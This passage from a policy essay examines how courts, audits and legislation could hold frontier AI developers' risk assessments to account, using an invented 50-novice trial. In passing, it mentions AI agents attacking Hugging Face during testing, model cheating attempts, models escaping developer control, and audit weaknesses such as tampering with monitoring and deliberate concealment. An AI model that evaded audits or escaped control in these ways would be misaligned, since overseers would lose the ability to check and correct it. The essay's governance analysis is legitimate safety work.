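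The survey questioned judges by telephone, without briefs or expert witnesses, so it measured what they already knew, not what they could learn during a case. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) came closer to testing that by giving Florida trial judges a description of a psychological study, which in some versions had a serious flaw such as a missing control group. The judges were about as willing to admit the flawed versions as the sound one.

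The later survey most similar to Gatowski's had more encouraging results. In it, 164 judges from 39 states answered questions about forensic science. Their views of which methods had scientific support were fairly consistent with the research, and their estimates of error rates were better than those of many laypeople. But all of these judges had attended courses at the National Judicial College, so they were probably better informed than the average judge, and the survey did not repeat Gatowski's test.

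These results support Judge Bazelon's worry about judges who lack technical training, at least when a case depends on measurement. A judge who does not understand error rates might treat METR's 11.3-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol as a fact, or dismiss the test because its confidence interval is wide. An independent expert could help her avoid both mistakes.

### Whether fear of lawsuits slows agencies down

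In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court blamed intrusive judges for leading "litigation-averse agencies" to take more time and write longer environmental impact statements. The broader version of this argument, which scholars call the ossification thesis, holds that agencies afraid of losing in court spend so much effort defending each rule that they make fewer rules or stop making them.

The best-known evidence that judicial review changes how agencies regulate is a case study by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst of the federal traffic safety agency, which lost *State Farm*. After courts rejected some of its safety standards in the 1970s, the agency shifted from writing standards towards recalling defective cars, which courts were much more willing to uphold. An AI regulator could similarly retreat from questioning developers' conclusions to fining them for late paperwork.

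Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the thesis on much larger samples. In a 2010 article covering more than twenty years of federal rulemaking, they found that procedural requirements did not seriously hinder agencies in most cases. Two years later, they examined the Interior Department's regulations from 1950 to 1990, a period that includes the rise of stricter judicial review, and called the evidence for ossification mixed and relatively weak. Both studies measured how many rules agencies issued and how quickly. They could not count rules that officials never started, and an agency can issue as many rules as before while avoiding the subjects most likely to end in court, so the results are compatible with Mashaw and Harfst's.

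Ruple and Race found that NEPA impact statements that took longer to prepare were less likely to be challenged. The reason is unclear. Agencies may have used the extra time to negotiate with likely opponents, or to fix problems, in which case fear of litigation did some good. Schifman, who wants to limit the remedies in NEPA cases, argues that uncertainty raises the cost of projects even when the agency wins. That is plausible, but the median times he relies on do not measure that cost.

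### What carries over to AI developers

The studies of judges are the most relevant to AI because the same courts would hear the cases. Gatowski studied state judges, and California, Florida and the four nonprofits all sued in state courts.

The win rates are the least relevant, because they partly reflect deference that courts would not give a developer. An attorney general can also wait for a strong case and settle a doubtful one, so even a long run of state victories would be weak evidence about the typical assessment.

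The research on remands applies only where a public body has made a decision that a court can send back. A company that loses an enforcement suit faces penalties or an injunction, which should change its behaviour more reliably than an order to give better reasons. But a company also has more reason than an agency to write its risk assessments defensively, since an agency does not pay damages for a poor environmental statement.

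The figures on time suggest that court cases could move much more slowly than model releases. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI began releasing its successor, Astra, in September. At that pace, a case that lasted one year and seven months would end about six models later. An enforcement suit might well take longer than a NEPA case, because the parties would have to collect documents and question witnesses.

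A judgment that came too late to affect the model that prompted the suit could still affect what developers reuse, such as a safety framework, a test-scoring method or the computers they run experiments on. If a judge ruled in 2028 that a company's way of counting cheating attempts was misleading, the company would have to stop using it for its next model, though the ruling would not help anyone Sol had already harmed.

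## Legal designs that would give risk assessments force

A court can do little with a frontier AI risk assessment unless a law attaches consequences to it. Proposed reforms include fixed limits on risk, approval before release, independent audits and larger fines. Congress may soon consider some of these. Democrats take control in January 2027, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that some sceptical Republicans might help them, although President Trump has resisted anything that could hold the industry back.

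The designs differ most when the evidence is ambiguous, as an invented example shows.

### An invented trial with fifty novices

Suppose a developer's safety framework rules out releasing any model that would enable 10% or more of novices to complete a laboratory task needed to make a dangerous virus. The developer gives its new model to 50 novices, who attempt a harmless version of the task. Three succeed, and the developer announces that the model is "below threshold".

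The observed success rate is 6% (3 ÷ 50), but another 50 novices might have done better or worse. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, here about 1% to 17%. If the true rate were at the upper end, there would be only a 2.5% chance of three or fewer successes, and if it were at the lower end, there would be the same chance of three or more.

The 10% threshold lies inside that range. A model with a true rate of exactly 10% would produce a result this reassuring, with three or fewer successes, in about 25% of trials. That probability is the sum of C(50, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(50−k) for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, where C(50, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 50.

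| Legal rule | What the judge would ask | How "below threshold" would fare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to publish | Did the developer publish a summary? | It complies |
| Ban on misleading statements | Would the wording mislead a reader? | Vulnerable if the developer left out the uncertainty |
| Review for a reasoned explanation | Did the decision-maker deal with the uncertainty? | Fails if nobody did, but probably survives if somebody explained it |
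| Standard the developer must prove it meets | Has the developer shown that the true rate is below 10%? | Fails at 95% confidence, but could pass on the ordinary civil standard |

Suppose three of 50 novices succeed in a trial, and the developer reports that its model is below a 10% threshold. If the law only required the developer to publish its assessment, a judge would have no reason to examine the trial. If the law banned misleading statements, the developer's wording would matter. "Three of 50 novices succeeded" is true, but "below threshold" presents an uncertain estimate as a fact, and an attorney general could call that misleading without proving that the true rate was above 10%. But if the developer's framework defined the threshold as the rate observed in a trial of 50 people, "below threshold" would be accurate, even if it revealed little about the model.

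A court could normally review for a reasoned explanation only if a public body had relied on the trial. A judge would probably send the decision back if the agency had treated 6% as the true rate, but would probably uphold it if the agency had discussed the interval and explained why, for example, the developer's other safeguards made up for the uncertainty.

If the developer has to prove that the true rate is below 10%, the result depends on how sure the judge must be. The developer loses if the standard is 95% confidence. But civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. If a judge initially considered every success rate equally likely, the test results would lead the judge to put the probability of a true rate below 10% at about 76%, and the developer would win. A legislature that wants a demanding standard has to specify the required confidence as well as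 who has the burden of proof.

The developer could meet a 95% requirement by testing more people. If 15 of 250 novices succeeded, the rate would still be 6%, but the interval would run from about 3% to just under 10%. With 50 novices, the developer would meet the requirement only if none succeeded.

### Safety standards and approval before release

A substantive safety standard limits how dangerous a model may be, so a developer can't comply just by describing the danger accurately. Dutch planning law has used a numerical limit of this kind since 2004. It generally bars new homes where a resident's chance of dying in an accident at a hazardous plant would exceed one in a million per year. AI developers' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical risk limits, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

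Engineers can estimate how often chemical tanks leak because many have leaked. Nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted epidemics, so a one-in-a-million limit might produce only false precision. A legislature could instead limit something measurable, such as the novices' success rate, and accept that it is an imperfect guide to the danger. The regulator would have to update the test as models changed.

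*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier models safe, and adding specific rules over time. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The recommendation assumes that the regulator supervises developers closely and is better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. A judge in an enforcement suit would get little help from a principle like "safe and secure" if no regulator had explained what it required.

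Senate negotiators are also considering a broad duty. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published the text by mid-September. If the final wording refers to a goal, a developer might comply by making a serious effort, even if its model remained dangerous.

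Requiring approval before release would be stricter, because uncertainty about a model's safety would keep it off the market. Drug companies have to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise risky models, and could demand more tests or safeguards first. He also suggests that developers might need approval before a large training run. They would submit a safety case that included their plans for testing, the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

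An approval law would give courts a public decision to review, but it would also let a regulator with too few experts hold up the whole industry. A deadline can limit the delay. In the United States, a company may start human trials of a new drug 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. A similar rule for AI would keep reviews short, but it would let a dangerous model through whenever the regulator was too busy to object. The rule therefore suits minor updates better than models with new dangerous abilities.

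Political pressure on the regulator is harder to prevent. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). A president could press an AI regulator to approve a favoured company's model or refuse a rival's. Written criteria and judicial review would make such pressure harder to hide, but would not remove it.

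### Binding commitments and full records

Legislators who can't agree on a safety limit can require developers to follow their own limits, as California's SB 53 does. The Federal Trade Commission has used consumer law in a similar way since the late 1990s, suing companies that broke the promises in their privacy policies. A company can avoid such suits by promising very little. A developer can do the same in its safety framework, or relax the framework before releasing a model that might not meet it.

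A legislature could prevent some of this by specifying what a framework must contain. The EU's Code of Practice already sets risk-management criteria for frameworks, as Stelling and colleagues note. A law could also let a developer tighten a threshold immediately but require it to wait 90 days before relying on a looser one. The developer would still choose the initial threshold, so this design works better alongside a minimum standard than as a replacement for one.

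A duty to give reasons and keep a full record would make a company explain its conclusions, much as *State Farm* makes an agency explain its decisions. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, is a demanding version of this duty. It requires documentation throughout a program's life so that authorities can audit how the manufacturer built and checked it. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) treat the standard as a model for AI and want developers to record how they weigh risks against other goals.

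Their paper also cites evidence against relying on paperwork. Research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster found that formal compliance had concealed the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts, a problem that more documentation would not have solved.

A record is harder to manipulate if the developer has to write the important parts before it knows the results. American law gives the sponsors of many clinical trials until 21 days after enrolling the first participant to register what they will measure. Under a similar rule, the hypothetical developer would have had to state before testing how many novices it would test and whether "10%" referred to the observed rate or to the upper end of the interval. The requirement would probably be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge if the developer could keep that record on file for investigators instead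 of publishing it.

### Four levels of audit

An audit adds a check by someone who didn't write the assessment. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that, from 2029, only registered auditors may audit AI systems for compliance with California law. These auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years. Nine days after signing the law, Governor Newsom ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines about a year early. His order also raised the possibility of placing state-designated auditors inside frontier AI companies.

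"Audit" can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to permanent inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | What it could find | What it could miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; other systems; any deliberate concealment | Already |
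| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, internal safety cases and staff | Careless practices; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | By mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
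| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The difference could matter in court. Suppose the invented developer had run its trial four times, with 50 new novices each time, and reported only the best result. An AAL-1 auditor, who relies heavily on what the company says, might never learn about the other three runs. An AAL-2 auditor would read internal records and repeat some of the tests, and would have a good chance of finding out.

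They also warn that an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the risk the company poses. The developer may run other versions internally with weaker safeguards, or make the audited model more dangerous by enabling a new tool after the audit. A judge who receives a favourable audit should therefore ask which version the auditor examined and whether it is still in use.

A shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious obstacle than the cost of audits. The paper loosely estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Both sums are small for a company with enough revenue to count as a large developer under SB 53.

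The auditors' independence is also a problem, because the companies they audit usually pay them. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge fraud. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. At AAL-3, they would also stop the audited company from paying the auditor. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR, and would benefit from greater demand for audits. However, these safeguards would also restrict those organisations.

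### Deference to audit

Caputo proposes that courts defer to an agency's use of AI only if the agency has had its systems properly audited. He calls this "deference to audit".

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to help decide disability claims. A judge usually can't tell whether the model works well. Under the proposal, she would check whether the agency had tested it for errors and bias, monitored its performance, recorded changes and obtained independent verification. If the agency had done these things, she would presume the technical part of the decision was reasonable, though a claimant could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias the auditor had missed. Otherwise, she would examine the decision more sceptically.

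The agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording what the model was for, how well it had performed in tests and who was responsible for it. It would have to revise the dossier and announce the change whenever an update significantly altered the model's results or reasoning. The dossier would also help challengers, who could search it for mistakes.

Caputo would make agencies earn the deference they already receive. For AI developers, who receive none in an enforcement suit, deference to audit would create a new legal privilege, a presumption in their favour. In the invented case, a clean audit might force the state to prove that the novices' true success rate was at least 10%, which a trial with 50 people and three successes cannot show. Developers also profit from releasing their models, whereas an agency has a legal duty to serve the public.

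Assessments of catastrophic risk are also harder to audit. An auditor can check a benefits model by asking experienced officials to decide a sample of the same claims. Caputo relies on such comparisons when he argues that people can test a system of audits against real outcomes. Nobody can check a forecast about an AI-assisted epidemic that way, because the event is rare and even one would be a disaster.

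In a safer version, a public regulator would decide whether to accept the developer's assessment, and a court would defer to the regulator's technical judgement only if a qualified auditor had checked the underlying tests. The court would defer only on what the auditor had examined, so an AAL-1 report could support a finding about one model's test scores but not a finding that the company had hidden nothing. After a significant change to the model, the court would stop deferring until someone repeated the relevant checks.

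Without a regulator to make that decision, the approach in California's SB 813 seems better than a presumption. The bill lets a jury consider an audit as evidence of care without treating the audit as conclusive.

### Technical help for judges

Even after an audit, a judge may hear two experts disagree about how to interpret the numbers. Federal judges in the United States and state judges in California can appoint their own experts. In 1996, a federal judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the evidence. Two years later, they reported that it did not show a link between the implants and connective tissue diseases.

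Judges rarely appoint their own experts. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, only about a fifth of federal trial judges said they had ever done so. One reason for caution is that a jury may trust a court's expert too much, especially in a field where specialists are divided. In a case about whether humans could lose control of AI, the choice of expert might decide the outcome. The risk is much smaller for a narrow question. For example, any competent statistician could explain why three successes in 50 trials do not establish a true rate below 10%.

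A specialist tribunal would have technical knowledge from the start. In Sweden's land and environment courts, technical judges trained in fields such as engineering decide cases together with legally trained judges. An AI tribunal could do the same, and its members would learn from one case to the next, although it might hear very few cases. Its members could also have conflicts of interest, because many qualified people have worked for a frontier developer or may want to. The tribunal could reduce this problem by drawing members for each case from a standing list and excluding anyone with a recent financial connection to the parties, but that would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

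Judges and their experts also need to see the evidence, some of which could help an attacker. Courts can issue protective orders that limit who may read a document and what they may do with it. Caputo suggests giving confidential material about AI systems to the court and, where appropriate, to the challengers' experts. Auditors and court experts could work under stricter arrangements, such as reading documents on the company's premises or testing a model in a secure environment where the company cannot watch.

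Secret evidence makes a ruling harder for the public to check. The judge can reduce this problem by publishing her reasoning without the dangerous details. In the invented case, she could disclose the number of novices, the number of successes and the statistical argument without describing the laboratory task.

### Wider rights to sue

The Clean Water Act lets people affected by pollution sue the polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case in court. A similar right to sue frontier AI developers would help if an attorney general lacked the staff to bring a case or did not want to sue a major local employer.

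Two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would create rights to sue over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). As the firm describes them, these rights would arise from a hacking incident, so they would be of little use to someone who thought a developer had underestimated a danger that had not yet caused harm.

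A competitor might abuse a right to sue earlier by bringing a weak case to delay a release or obtain internal documents. A legislature could limit private suits to breaches that are easy to prove, such as a missing assessment or a late audit, and leave disputes about the size of a risk to public authorities. Private claimants in federal court would still need standing, which Congress cannot waive.

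### Suspending a release

A court judgment against a developer may come too late unless somebody can stop the release in the meantime. Three current proposals would allow this, but they give judges different roles.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", Crowell & Moring report. The Senate draft would let the government block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Under a bill Anthropic has circulated, the Commerce Department would instead have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would have to be near-term and threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would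 also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

Under the FRONTIER Act or the Senate draft, a judge would probably review the government's findings with some deference. Under Anthropic's bill, she would have to decide for herself whether the risk was serious enough, and the government would normally carry the burden of proof. The result of the 50-novice trial would not come close to meeting that burden. Anthropic would be subject to this law, so it has an interest in a high standard. But the bill would protect developers from an order like the one that shut down Fable, for which the government gave little written evidence.

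Even agencies with emergency powers may hesitate to use them. In August 2024, the EPA suspended the weedkiller DCPA, its first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost 40 years. The agency had asked the manufacturer for safety studies in 2013. A suspension power would also be of limited use once a developer had published a model for anyone to download, because people could keep using their copies. For such models, the judge or regulator would have to act before publication.

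### Fines that grow with revenue

A fixed fine can be cheaper for a company than obeying the law. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would gain $50 million by releasing a model now instead of running a legally required test, and it expects a 10% chance of being fined. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so the expected fine would be $100,000, far less than the gain. The EU AI Act's maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of revenue, or $600 million for this developer. The expected fine would then be $60 million, which is more than the developer would gain by skipping the test.

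Very large fines are hard to justify when the law is vague, because a company could lose hundreds of millions of dollars over a reasonable disagreement about risk. They suit clear breaches better, such as skipping a required test or hiding test results. American agencies might have to seek these fines in court, since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) gave defendants the right to a jury in some civil-penalty cases.

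Fines deter little if the disaster would bankrupt the company anyway. Kierans and colleagues suggest rewarding good practice instead, by capping the liability of developers that obtain safety certification. They borrow the idea from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. A cap could persuade developers to accept outside scrutiny, but victims might not be compensated for losses above it, and developers would have less financial reason to prevent the worst accidents.

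### The case against strong review

All these designs would give judges more work, and several models can be released and replaced before a court case ends. If a judge kept a model off the market until then, people would lose its benefits. Security teams, for example, could not use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers discovered them. Strict deadlines and early rulings on suspension would help, but they would give judges less time to understand the evidence.

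Strong review also encourages defensive paperwork. According to Caputo, the EPA recently took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air, and in the process received 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. He expects standardised audits to be cheaper because agencies can reuse them across many decisions. But he accepts that his proposal would fail, and the dossier would only add another layer of procedure, if audit costs rose in step with model complexity.

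Judges can also get the science wrong, or impose their own view of how much safety is worth, as the court did in the asbestos case. A mistaken delay is usually easier to undo than a mistaken release. This supports letting courts suspend a model when there is good evidence of danger, but it is a weaker reason to let them choose between competing scientific estimates. Judges are less likely to go wrong if they ask whether the developer or regulator dealt with an obvious problem, such as the width of the interval in the novice trial.

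Developers might respond to strict review by testing less. If the invented developer had tested only ten novices, it might well have had no successes to report. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate would then run from zero to about 31%, so the result would be very weak evidence about the model, but it would look better than three successes in 50. Small trials are attractive to developers when the state has to prove that a model is dangerous. If the developer has to prove at 95% confidence that the success rate is below 10%, ten novices can never be enough, so the developer has a reason to test more.

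The burden of proof would not stop a developer from avoiding tests for dangers that the law does not mention, or from telling its staff to keep their doubts out of writing. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem with pilots who hid their mistakes. NASA now runs a confidential reporting system, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. An AI law could offer similar protection to developers that promptly report bad test results or errors in earlier assessments. The protection should cover what the report reveals about their testing, but not a later release of a model that they know is too dangerous.
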